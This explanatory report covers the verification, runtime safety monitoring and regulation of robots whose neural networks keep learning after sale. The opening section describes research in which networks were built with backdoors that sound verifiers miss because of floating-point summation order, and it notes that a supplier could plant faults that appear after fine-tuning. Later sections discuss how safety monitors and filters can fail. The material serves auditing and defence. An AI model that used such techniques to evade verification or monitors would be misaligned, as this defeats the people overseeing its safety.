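The two-weight proof above holds for exact arithmetic, but a robot's computer rounds. When both weights are at their upper limit of 1.2247, the speed is just below 1.5. But bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, spaces the numbers between 1 and 2 at intervals of 1/128, and the closest one to 1.2247 is 1.2266. If the computer stores both weights in this format, the arm moves at 1.504, even though projection worked as intended. The maker can prevent this by rounding the limits inwards, which lowers the upper limit here to 1.2188.

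Someone who wants to deceive an auditor can create a much larger gap. A verifier, a program that produces such proofs, is sound if everything it certifies is true. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) prove that a verifier can be sound for the exact network but unsound for the one a computer actually runs, because the order of additions can change a sum, which is also why exact replay is difficult. They built units whose sums depend on that order and connected them to backdoors in a digit classifier. On a graphics chip, one of the resulting networks was 98.11% accurate when it processed ten pictures at a time and 0.11% accurate when it processed one at a time.

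In tests of four such backdoors on eight well-known verifiers, every verifier missed at least two. The proof applies to interval bound propagation, among other methods. The attack requires a deliberately prepared network, and in an ordinary one a modest margin below the speed limit should cover the rounding errors. But a hostile supplier could prepare a pre-trained network for this attack, or plant a fault in it that appears after fine-tuning.

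According to Szász and colleagues, bound propagation is sound in practice if the computer always performs the additions in the same order and the verifier follows that order, with the same precision and rounding. A robot's auditor would then have to treat the chip and its software as part of the certified system, because replacing either could invalidate the proof even if no weight had changed. Another option is fixed-point arithmetic, in which rounding errors have a known limit. The checker in Reference-Tail Trust instead subtracts a bound on the rounding errors from its budget.

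### Properties without a formula

A proof also needs a property that a program can evaluate, such as "the output is at most 1.5." "The arm never exceeds this speed near a person" is harder to evaluate, because the network receives pixels and no known formula determines from pixels whether a person is near. An auditor could use images that people have labelled, but then the proof covers those images and, statistically, others drawn from the same conditions. If a second network detects the people instead, the guarantee depends on that detector's accuracy.

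Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues leave φ open so it could stand for something as broad as alignment, but in their experiments it measured accuracy. Anisimov and colleagues argue that engineers can often list forbidden actions even if they cannot predict all the consequences. This is plausible for actions like leaving a marked work area, but less so for putting a power bank on a stove, which requires the same movement as putting it on a tray.

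Some requirements, such as handling a frightened patient gently or refusing to help a burglar, are harder still. People usually recognise a violation, but nobody can yet state the rule precisely enough for a program to check it. The best available φ would be a collection of human judgements, and a box computed from it would guarantee only that the network keeps agreeing with those judgements most of the time. Makers can define limits on speed, force and reach much more exactly, but it is simpler to enforce these by checking each command the network produces than by confining its weights.

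## Can limits outside the learning network keep the robot safe?

In runtime assurance, an unverified controller, such as a neural network, generates each command, and a separate monitor checks it before it reaches the motors. If the command is unsafe, a simple, verified backup controller takes over. The Simplex architecture is the version that switches completely between the two controllers.

The unverified controller can also be a person. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a student pilot who passed out in a tight turn over Arizona in May 2016. His F-16 dropped from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. A collision-avoidance system then levelled the wings, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

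The system would have responded the same way whatever had caused the dive, which is why the approach suits a robot that keeps learning. Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers don't have to verify the safety mechanism again when the main controller changes. If an update triggers a fault hidden in a pre-trained network, the resulting commands still have to pass the monitor. But the researchers say that engineers using runtime assurance still need some confidence in the main controller.

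### One decision cycle

Suppose that a robot is moving towards a person who is standing still. At speed *v* and with maximum braking *b*, it needs a distance of at least

*v*² / (2*b*)

to stop. At 1 m/s, with braking of 2 m/s², this is 0.25 metres, before any allowance for reaction time.

In the Simplex decision rule given in *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022), the monitor predicts the state that the requested command would lead to one time step later. If that state is safe, the command goes through unchanged. Otherwise, the backup command replaces it.

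Suppose the robot is 0.40 metres from the person, moving towards them at 1 m/s and making ten decisions per second. The network commands an acceleration of 1 m/s². The monitor calculates that a tenth of a second later the robot would be 0.295 metres away and moving at 1.1 m/s. Stopping from that speed takes 0.3025 metres, so the monitor rejects the command and the backup controller brakes. If the network had commanded a constant speed, the robot would have been 0.30 metres away and needed only 0.25 metres to stop, so the monitor would have allowed it.

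The monitor has to act while the robot can still stop. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and heading toward it at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit anything yet, but no controller can prevent the crash.

Engineers also have to decide when the network regains control. If it does so as soon as the danger has passed, the robot may switch rapidly between accelerating and braking near the limit. Alternatively, the backup can stay in control until a further condition is met, such as a person pressing a reset button.

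### Correcting a command instead of replacing it

A control barrier function allows smaller interventions. It is a formula *h* for the remaining safety margin, which must never become negative. For the robot at distance *d* from the person,

*h* = *d* − *v*² / (2*b*)

The filter lets the margin shrink, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero. Its rate of change must be at least −γ*h*, where γ is a number that the engineers choose. If *a* is the robot's acceleration towards the person, this works out as

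*a* ≤ *b* (γ*h* / *v* − 1)

With γ = 5 per second and the same speed and brakes as before, the robot may still accelerate at up to 1 m/s² at 0.55 metres. At 0.40 metres it must slow down by at least 0.5 m/s², and at 0.25 metres it must brake fully. If the network's command already brakes hard enough, the filter leaves it unchanged. For a robot with many joints and several limits, a standard optimisation program finds the permitted command closest to the network's own.

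The guarantee holds only if the numbers in the formula are right. If the robot takes 0.1 seconds to react, it needs another 0.1 metres. If the person is walking towards it at 1.6 m/s, they cover 0.96 metres while it reacts and brakes, so the required distance grows to 1.31 metres. Worn brakes make the filter start braking too late. If they achieve only 1 m/s² and the robot begins to brake at 0.25 metres, it hits the person at about 0.7 m/s. Engineers can allow for this by using the worst braking they expect, but the robot will then keep farther away and work more slowly.

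An auditor therefore needs to recheck such a filter after the gripper, payload or floor changes, even if the network's weights stay the same.

### Neural networks that learned in flight

NASA put limits of this kind around neural networks that learned during flight in a heavily modified F-15. The networks were meant to help pilots control a damaged plane. In 2006, according to *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System*, researchers simulated failures in the air while the networks learned in real time.

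Three small networks, for roll, pitch and yaw, added corrections to a conventional controller. The first version to fly had 23 inputs, each with its own weight. The learning program adjusted the weights 80 times a second to reduce the difference between the aircraft's actual and intended movement.

Engineers limited the learning itself by capping the size of every weight and giving each input a dead zone, so that the network ignored small errors. They set the width of the dead zone to 120% of the errors they had seen in simulated flights of a healthy aircraft. The networks ran on a separate research computer that had no duplicate. The main flight computers, which had duplicates, could disconnect it and return to conventional control.

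The first safety monitor disconnected the network when the aircraft exceeded fixed limits on quantities such as acceleration and altitude. In a simulation that Larson, Burken and colleagues describe in *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test*, the network suddenly commanded a hard, sustained pitch-up. The monitor reacted at 6 g (six times the force of gravity), but the aircraft's momentum carried it to about 10.5 g. The monitor had acted too late, as a robot would if it started to brake only when it reached a person.

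The engineers then added a "floating limiter", which put a moving window around the network's commands. Within the window, the commands could change as fast as the aircraft's control surfaces could move. The window moved slowly, so a command that kept pushing in one direction soon reached its edge. The limiter then slowed the command and sent a signal to stop learning. If the push continued for another 0.10 to 0.25 seconds, depending on the axis, the flight computer disconnected the network. With the limiter, the same fault produced a peak of about 2.3 g. The team inserted such faults at half-second intervals throughout simulated manoeuvres, which gave 40 runs for a 20-second manoeuvre.

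The results in flight were mixed. One test simulated a jammed stabilator, a tail surface that controls both pitch and roll. Pilots rated how well they could hold formation with another aircraft, with lower numbers being better. Burken, Hanson and colleagues report in *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws* that the average rating was 4 without learning and 5 with the first version of the networks, though they note that a definitive comparison would need more ratings.

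One pilot found that the aircraft tended to rock from side to side as he tried to correct it. In *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, Bosworth and Williams-Hayes traced this mostly to a single neural network weight, which fed rolling motion into the pitch control. Increasing another weight would have cancelled the effect, but that weight hardly changed because the errors stayed inside its dead zone, a limit meant to make learning safer.

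Burken and colleagues describe the redesign, which used different inputs, smaller dead zones and slower learning during violent manoeuvres. The average rating improved to 3. In one rolling manoeuvre, the largest error was 7 degrees per second, compared with about 14 without learning.

Another test made the aircraft less stable by changing how its canards, small wings ahead of the main ones, responded to the angle of the airflow. Bosworth, in *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft*, reports that learning clearly helped. For the largest failure tested both with and without learning, it raised the phase margin, a measure of how far a control loop is from instability, from 17 to 46 degrees. But the weights kept changing when the pilot repeated a manoeuvre, and one reached its limit. The continued learning made the aircraft follow commands more closely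 but reduced another stability margin.

In a summary of the flights, Bosworth notes that the safety monitors disconnected the network only after very aggressive pilot inputs, so the rocking motion had stayed within the limits. To explain the motion, the engineers had to put the recorded weights into a model of the aircraft and vary them one at a time. This internal audit was feasible because there were so few weights.

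### What NASA concluded about verification

The flights did not lead to approval for ordinary air traffic. Jacklin (2008) wrote in *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software* that the US aviation regulator had not certified any flight controller that learned in this way. Proofs of stability required a model of the aircraft, which damage could invalidate, and did not establish how fast the controller would learn. Testers also could not compare the learned weights with a correct set, because several sets might work equally well or none might work well.

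Jacklin saw two ways to close the gap. Engineers could require less of the learning controller, so that they could test it against a narrow specification, or they could add tools to monitor it continuously in flight. One tool already tested on the F-15 estimated how reliable the network's output was at each moment. Gupta, Guenther and colleagues, who also worked on the project, similarly thought such controllers were safe to use only if engineers could verify them properly.

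NASA later tested a different adaptive controller, designed for its Space Launch System rocket, on an F/A-18. *Adaptive Augmenting Control Flight Characterization Experiment on an F/A-18* lists "Do no harm" as the first of the controller's three design aims, meaning that the system should return to the basic controller when adaptation is not needed. A robot maker could follow the same rule by letting the learned part of a controller act only when the audited part performs badly.

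### Filters on humanoid robots

Researchers have recently used barrier functions on physical humanoids. *Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots via Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2026) reports experiments on TOCABI, a robot with 33 joints. The researchers tested whether it could balance on one leg and keep both hands within set boundaries during tai chi movements, and whether it could avoid obstacles while a person steered it remotely.

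*Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching* (2026) compares systems that several other groups have used with the G1, a humanoid from Unitree. ConstrainedMimic, the system closest to the case of a learning robot, enforces limits on movement policies trained beforehand. It has run on a physical G1, but it assumes that the positions of surrounding objects are already known. Another system, p-SSA, gets obstacle positions from an Apple Vision Pro headset rather than from sensors on the robot.

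The electrical-switching study uses a depth camera on the robot. Its filter has to ignore the object the robot is supposed to touch, so an operator selects that object for exclusion. This is a sensible solution, but the filter offers no protection for anything excluded by mistake. None of these systems appears to have been run with a policy that kept learning.

In principle, the safety filter should also work for a policy that keeps learning, provided that learning cannot change the filter or its sensors. If one network both chose the movements and located people, an update could change how it did both, and the filter might receive the wrong distance to a person just when the policy began choosing more dangerous movements. NASA kept its learning networks and safety monitors on separate computers. A robot maker could do the same and also keep the network that detects people frozen.

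Some researchers would rather remove the filter once training is over. *CBF-RL* (2025) applies one during training and also rewards safe behaviour. A humanoid trained this way to climb stairs still behaved safely without the filter. The paper argues against relying on a filter during use because the policy may never learn the limit itself. This is a reasonable argument for a robot that has stopped learning. But if the robot keeps learning, its safety again depends on weights that the next update may change, so the maker should keep the filter as well.

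An auditor can also learn about the network from how often the filter corrects its commands. Suppose the filter corrected one command in 10,000 before an update and one in 100 afterwards. The robot may still not have broken any limit, but it now depends on the filter much more, and the auditor should find out why.

### Robots without a safe stop

The stopping-distance example assumes that a robot at rest is safe. An aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, so engineers may use a safe circling path as its backup. A humanoid can stand still only by continually adjusting its balance. Cutting the power, which makes most factory machines safe, makes a walking humanoid fall. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) call this problem the "fail-passive gap" in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*.

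A Siemens team built a work cell of about 3 by 1.5 metres around a Unitree G1, with a light curtain across the open side. When someone breaks the beam, a safety computer outside the robot sends a wireless stop command, and the G1's own walking controller brings it to a balanced standstill. The robot also halts if it loses radio contact, and it can't resume after a stop until a person resets it.

Engineers can calculate how reliable most of this chain is. In a comparable Siemens emergency stop, the parts that detect a hazard and order the stop have a combined rate of about six dangerous failures per billion hours. Ding and colleagues have no such figure for the last step, stopping the robot without it falling over, so they don't claim that the complete system meets the required safety level.

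This seriously weakens the argument for outside limits on a learning robot, because an update that changes the balancing policy also changes the emergency stop. The maker could freeze that policy and let only the arms learn, but new arm movements can still upset the robot's balance, so an auditor would have to test emergency stops during those movements.

Limits outside the learning network can provide partial protection. Ding and colleagues cite a learned monitor that predicts whether a humanoid can still stop safely and intervenes before it no longer can. The monitor estimates a probability rather than guaranteeing a safe stop, and it is itself a network that needs auditing. In a factory, a light curtain can keep people out of reach of a falling robot, but this is impractical in a family kitchen, where a wheeled base that stays upright without power may be the better choice.

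### Harms that distance and speed do not reveal

An auditor who trusts the filter might be able to skip the network if the robot is an arm that moves identical boxes behind a fence. The main hazards there are collisions and excessive force, and engineers can measure both. But a home robot can do harm while obeying every limit on collisions and force. It can put a power bank on a stove, as in the HazardArena experiments, hand a knife to a child slowly and gently, or stand still and reveal what its camera saw in a bedroom.

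One reply is to give the filter more information. *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching* describes work by Selvaggio and colleagues on robot arms, where barrier functions enforce rules that depend on what objects are nearby. A rule might forbid carrying a full cup over a laptop. Their system needs a map of the scene prepared in advance, which is realistic for a laboratory bench but less so for a home where people move things every day.

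Engineers can also check the plan before the robot starts to move. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that existing filters focus on hazards such as collisions, and adds a check of high-level commands. The check tests whether a vehicle could still reach its checkpoints, avoid restricted areas and stay within its remaining budget. A household robot could use a similar check to reject "take the knife to the child" before any joint moves, but someone has to write the rule, and the checker has to recognise both the knife and the child.

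Recognizing objects such as knives will usually require another neural network, which may miss a knife wrapped in a towel even if the maker freezes the network's weights. Privacy needs other limits, such as deleting video quickly and restricting which data can leave the robot. Like a speed limit, these work without any knowledge of the learning network's weights. They would not stop the robot from telling a visitor what it saw that morning, because speaking to people is part of its job.

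## What do regulators require of machines that keep learning?

Product-safety law usually requires the maker to show before sale that a machine's design meets the legal requirements, sometimes with an outside examiner's approval. Every copy must then match that design, but a robot that learns at work gradually departs from it. European and American rules now allow some changes after sale if the maker planned and described them beforehand, but the rules differ on how precise the description must be and who checks it.

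### The EU Machinery Regulation

The European Union's main law for robots will change on 20 January 2027, when *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, replaces a directive from 2006. The regulation notes in its recitals that machines can now learn to perform new actions, and cites a 2020 European Commission report that found gaps in the old directive. A robot sold for private homes may fall outside the new law, because most domestic appliances come under other rules.

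Makers can assess most machines themselves and declare that they comply. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, a summary of the law, lists six categories that a notified body, an independent examiner authorised by a government, must assess. Four are mechanical, such as lifts for servicing vehicles. The other two are safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning, and machines with such safety systems built in. In these machines, the compulsory examination covers only the learning safety system.

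Whether a robot must undergo the compulsory examination can therefore depend on which part of it learns. The law defines a safety function as one that carries out a protective measure and whose failure could increase a risk. A network that learns better ways to fold towels does not perform a safety function unless it also detects people and stops the arm. A maker that lets one network learn movements and keeps a separate, frozen system for stopping the robot may therefore avoid the examination, which gives makers an incentive to adopt the separation that NASA used on its F-15. That separation is harder to achieve in a walking humanoid, because its balancing policy is part of its emergency stop.

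A safety system may still need an examiner even if it is frozen. Devices that detect people are on a second list. *Draft MEG meeting minutes* (2026), from the Machinery Expert Group, which advises the Commission, expl​ain that makers may assess products on this list themselves only if they fully apply European standards that cover all the relevant requirements. When the group met in April 2026, the Commission was still preparing its first decision listing standards under the new law.

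### What "self-evolving" means

The Regulation does not define "self-evolving behaviour". Intertek (2025), a testing company, reads the term broadly enough to include networks that stopped learning before sale. On this reading, the evolution happened during training and still affects the machine's behaviour, which is hard to predict even when learning has stopped. Most safety components based on machine learning would then need assessment by a notified body, even if their weights are frozen.

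The text seems to fit a narrower reading better. It requires makers to consider hazards that may arise during a machine's life from an "intended evolution" of its behaviour, and it mentions changes "during the learning phase". Both phrases more naturally describe a machine that changes after sale. Intertek also sells the assessments that its reading would make compulsory. But its point about unpredictability is sound, since a frozen network can fail in ways that nobody anticipated. The Commission's official guide could settle the question, but IBF Solutions, a machinery-safety firm, says that only draft chapters exist and that they may still change.

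### Assessing changes before they happen

The maker's risk assessment must cover hazards that are foreseeable when the machine goes on sale and that arise from the ways it is intended to change. It should also cover planned software updates. The maker therefore has to do most of the work before the machine is switched on, when the evidence is weakest. Bakman and colleagues proved that no amount of testing a network's outputs can guarantee how it will behave after an update.

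The European Union limits what the machine may learn. The maker must set the limits of the safety functions in the risk assessment, and neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard. A self-evolving control system must not make the machine act outside its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the machine at all times. A filter outside the network could keep the machine within its movement space, but the defined task is much harder to express as a limit.

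Some of the records an auditor would want become compulsory. A machine must be able to show at any time which software it needs to operate safely, and must collect evidence of changes to its software. Makers must enable a log of the safety software versions uploaded after sale, which must be kept for five years after each upload. For self-evolving machines, data on the decisions of software-based safety systems must remain available for one year.

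These rules leave gaps for a robot that trains itself. Nobody uploads anything when a robot changes its own weights, so the five-year log might not cover the new version. The decision records cover only safety systems, so a maker could lawfully discard last month's weights for the network that moves the arm. The rules also do not expressly require the maker to keep complete snapshots or the training data, and an investigator cannot replay an update without them.

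### When a change requires a new assessment

Someone who makes a "substantial modification" to a machine takes on the duties of its manufacturer and has to assess it again. Under the Machinery Regulation, three conditions must hold together:

- The manufacturer did not foresee or plan the change.
- The change creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk.
- The machine now needs new guards or protective devices that require changes to its safety control system, or extra measures to keep it stable or strong enough.

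A robot's nightly training might teach it to swing its arm faster past people, a result that its maker did not plan when it planned the training. If planning the training is enough, the change is not a substantial modification, however dangerous it is. Even if the maker had to foresee the result itself, the third condition might not be met, because more training could fix the fault without any new guard. Either way, manufacturers who have reason to believe that a product breaks the rules must immediately correct, withdraw or recall it.

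The rules are stricter for a safety component that learns. If a notified body has certified its design, the certificate lasts at most five years, and the maker must report any modification to the approved type that may affect compliance. Each such modification needs additional approval. Whether nightly learning modifies the approved type depends on how the examiner defines the type. If the type is one snapshot of the network, the maker might need 365 approvals a year. If it includes the learning procedure and fixed limits on the result, updates within those limits might need none. A certified region of weights, where feasible, would be one such limit.

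The maker can also choose a procedure called full quality assurance. The notified body then approves the maker's system for designing and testing its products, audits it periodically and may visit without warning. The maker reports planned changes to this system. This procedure suits frequent updates better, because the notified body can concentrate on how the maker tests each version. But it was written for manufacturing, and its text does not specify how it applies to products that change after they leave the factory.

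### The AI Act and its delay

Article 15 of the EU's 2024 AI Act addresses continued learning more directly. It requires makers of high-risk systems that keep learning after sale to reduce the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence the system's future inputs. For example, a robot that keeps away from a resident who moves unpredictably records little about that person, so it does not learn to work safely near them.

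Article 43 of the AI Act requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, which the Act defines more broadly than the Machinery Regulation. An unplanned change qualifies if it affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose, even if the machine needs no new guard. But if a system keeps learning, changes do not count if the maker determined them in advance and described them in the technical documents for the first assessment. The exception covers changes to the system "and its performance", so a description that says only that the maker will "keep training on new data" is probably not enough.

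Neither article currently binds robot makers. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules by at least a year when it entered into force on 27 July 2026. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses that the Act lists, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Its stated reasons for the postponement include delays in preparing standards and setting up national authorities.

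The Omnibus also took machinery out of the Act's direct high-risk rules. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that this exempts machines from the Act's technical obligations in favour of sector-specific rules. The Commission must add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. These must reflect Article 15 and the Act's provisions on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents.

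The list includes the AI Act's rules on technical documents, which require a description of changes determined in advance, but it omits Article 43, which explicitly exempts such changes from a new assessment. Robot makers may therefore have to describe their planned changes without getting the exemption. They would have to rely on the vaguer words "foreseen or planned" in the Machinery Regulation.

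The new requirements will cover only high-risk AI, a classification that for products depends on whether the law requires a third-party assessment. A manufacturer that excludes learning from the robot's safety functions might therefore avoid both assessment by a notified body and the additional AI rules.

### Change plans for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gives more detail on what a maker should describe in advance. A law passed in 2022 lets it authorise a predetermined change control plan together with a medical device. The maker may then make the planned changes without a new application. The agency's guidance on AI, finalised in December 2024, divides a plan into three parts.

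The first part describes each planned change, including whether software or a person will make it and whether all devices will change in the same way. The second, the modification protocol, sets out how the maker will collect data, retrain the network, test the result against fixed criteria and release the update. The third assesses the benefits and risks of each change, and of all the changes together. The combined assessment is useful because Bach and colleagues found that the effect of several harmless datasets on a language model's safety depended on their order.

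The guidance covers changes that software makes automatically, so it does not rule out learning in the field. But the changes must be specific enough for the maker to verify and validate, and an update that fails the criteria must not go into use. In practice, these conditions suit batch updates better than continuous ones. A device that trained overnight and switched to the new version only after it passed its tests might meet them, while one that adjusted its weights after every movement could hardly do so.

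### Aviation and industrial robots

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is more restrictive. The second issue of its guidance on machine learning, from 2024, covers networks that finish learning before approval and stay frozen afterwards. It offers no route to approval for a network that, like NASA's, learns in flight. The Omnibus may eventually force EASA to address such networks, because future EU aviation rules on AI safety components must take the AI Act's technical requirements into account, including the one on feedback loops.

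The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, specifies more explicitly than before which safety functions a robot needs and how reliably they must work. It has no special procedure for robots that keep learning, so a factory would presumably treat a learned change to a safety function like any other modification and test the function again. The standard does not apply to robots in healthcare or private homes.

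### A care robot that learns every night

The table shows how the different rules would treat a hypothetical care-home robot that fetches drinks and steadies residents as they stand up. Every night the robot trains on the day's recordings, and in the morning it starts work with new weights. The two medical rows apply if the maker sells it as a medical device, and the aviation row covers the same kind of learning in an aircraft.

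| Rules | Status in December 2026 | Consequence of nightly updates |
|---|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation, with a frozen safety system | Apply from 20 January 2027 | The maker assesses the planned learning before sale. A new assessment follows only a substantial modification |
| Machinery Regulation, with a safety system that also learns | Apply from 20 January 2027 | A notified body examines the system before sale and must approve changes to the approved type that may affect compliance |
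| AI Act, for a high-risk medical device | Apply from 2 August 2028 | A substantial modification requires a new assessment, but changes described in advance do not count |
| FDA change plan | Available now | No new application if every update follows the authorised plan |
| EASA guidance | Available now | No route to approval |
| ISO 10218:2025 | Published | Does not cover care robots |

The same robot could therefore need one approval, several hundred or none, depending mainly on what its maker calls it and where the learning takes place, although the risk to residents does not vary in this way. A robot that learns to pull too hard on someone's arm can injure them even if its collision detector is frozen and certified.

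A change plan for this robot would have to be specific. It could allow training on recordings of fetching and steadying, exclude new tasks, cap the force the robot applies to a resident's arm, and require each new version to pass a fixed set of tests before morning. If a version failed, the robot would keep the previous day's weights.

Even good tests are less reassuring when a robot updates often. Suppose that a robot updates daily, that one update in twenty makes it unacceptably dangerous, and that the tests catch 99% of these. The robot would produce about 18 dangerous versions a year, and one would pass the tests roughly every five and a half years. If 100 such robots learned separately, about 18 dangerous versions would go into service every year. An examiner should therefore judge the error rate of the whole procedure over its lifetime and across the fleet.

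### Rules tied to the moment of release

Most rules for advanced AI also focus on models before release. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, argue that this focus works less well as more progress comes from outside the model itself. A released model can improve when users give it more computing time, better tools or restricted data, and its developer cannot anticipate every combination. The researchers, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, expect robot bodies and continual learning to add to the problem. A model that was safe at release could become unsafe if someone feeds it harmful data or if it accidentally unlearns its safety training.

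According to the column in Mint, regulators often decide which models to examine by the computing power used in training or the number of weights. A small model that keeps learning could therefore become far more capable than its size suggests and still stay below the threshold.

One objection is that the original model still determines most of what a system can do. Goemans and colleagues accept that examining it remains necessary, but they also want other kinds of oversight. Evidence from robots supports both sides. Examining the first snapshot would not have revealed what Physical Intelligence's robots gained from RECAP, but the company's next general model did about as well without that special training.

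For continual learning, Goemans and colleagues suggest monitoring after release, though they add that much depends on how developers build such systems. They also discuss regulating the companies that build products on top of a model, and checking how an organisation manages risk instead of examining only its models. Critics could object that such checks may become a formality and that there are too many product makers to supervise. Goemans and colleagues concede these difficulties but think that waiting for the present approach to fail would be worse.

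### Who pays for what a robot learns

If a robot injures someone because of something it learned in use, its developer may blame the owner's data and the owner may blame the developer's design. In the Mint column, a partner at an Indian law firm argues that the owner should pay. He compares AI developers to electricity companies, whose liability came to end at the household's meter. Developers would have to build safeguards that survive continual learning. Once they had, whoever puts the model to use would be strictly liable for any harm, even if that person had been careful.

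This would give a care home a strong reason to watch what its robot learns. But the comparison with electricity is weak, because the developer chooses how the robot learns, how quickly, and which limits it cannot cross. A supplier could hide a fault that appears only after the home gives the robot harmless training, and the home would have little chance of finding it. The proposal also depends on showing that the safeguards will last, and tests before release cannot show this.

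The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. A court deciding whether a product is defective must consider the effect of any ability to keep learning after sale. The directive's recitals add that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm this causes. A manufacturer can generally escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist at the time of sale, but not if the defect came from software or updates under the manufacturer's control.

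Owners can still become responsible for a robot by changing it themselves. A care home might use a service like Physical Intelligence's to train its robot for a task the manufacturer never planned, such as lifting residents out of bed. If the change meets the conditions for a substantial modification, the European Union treats the care home as the manufacturer and requires it to assess the robot again. A family that did the same to its own robot for private use would be exempt. To settle a dispute after an accident, a court would need to know which weights the robot was running and whose data had changed them.
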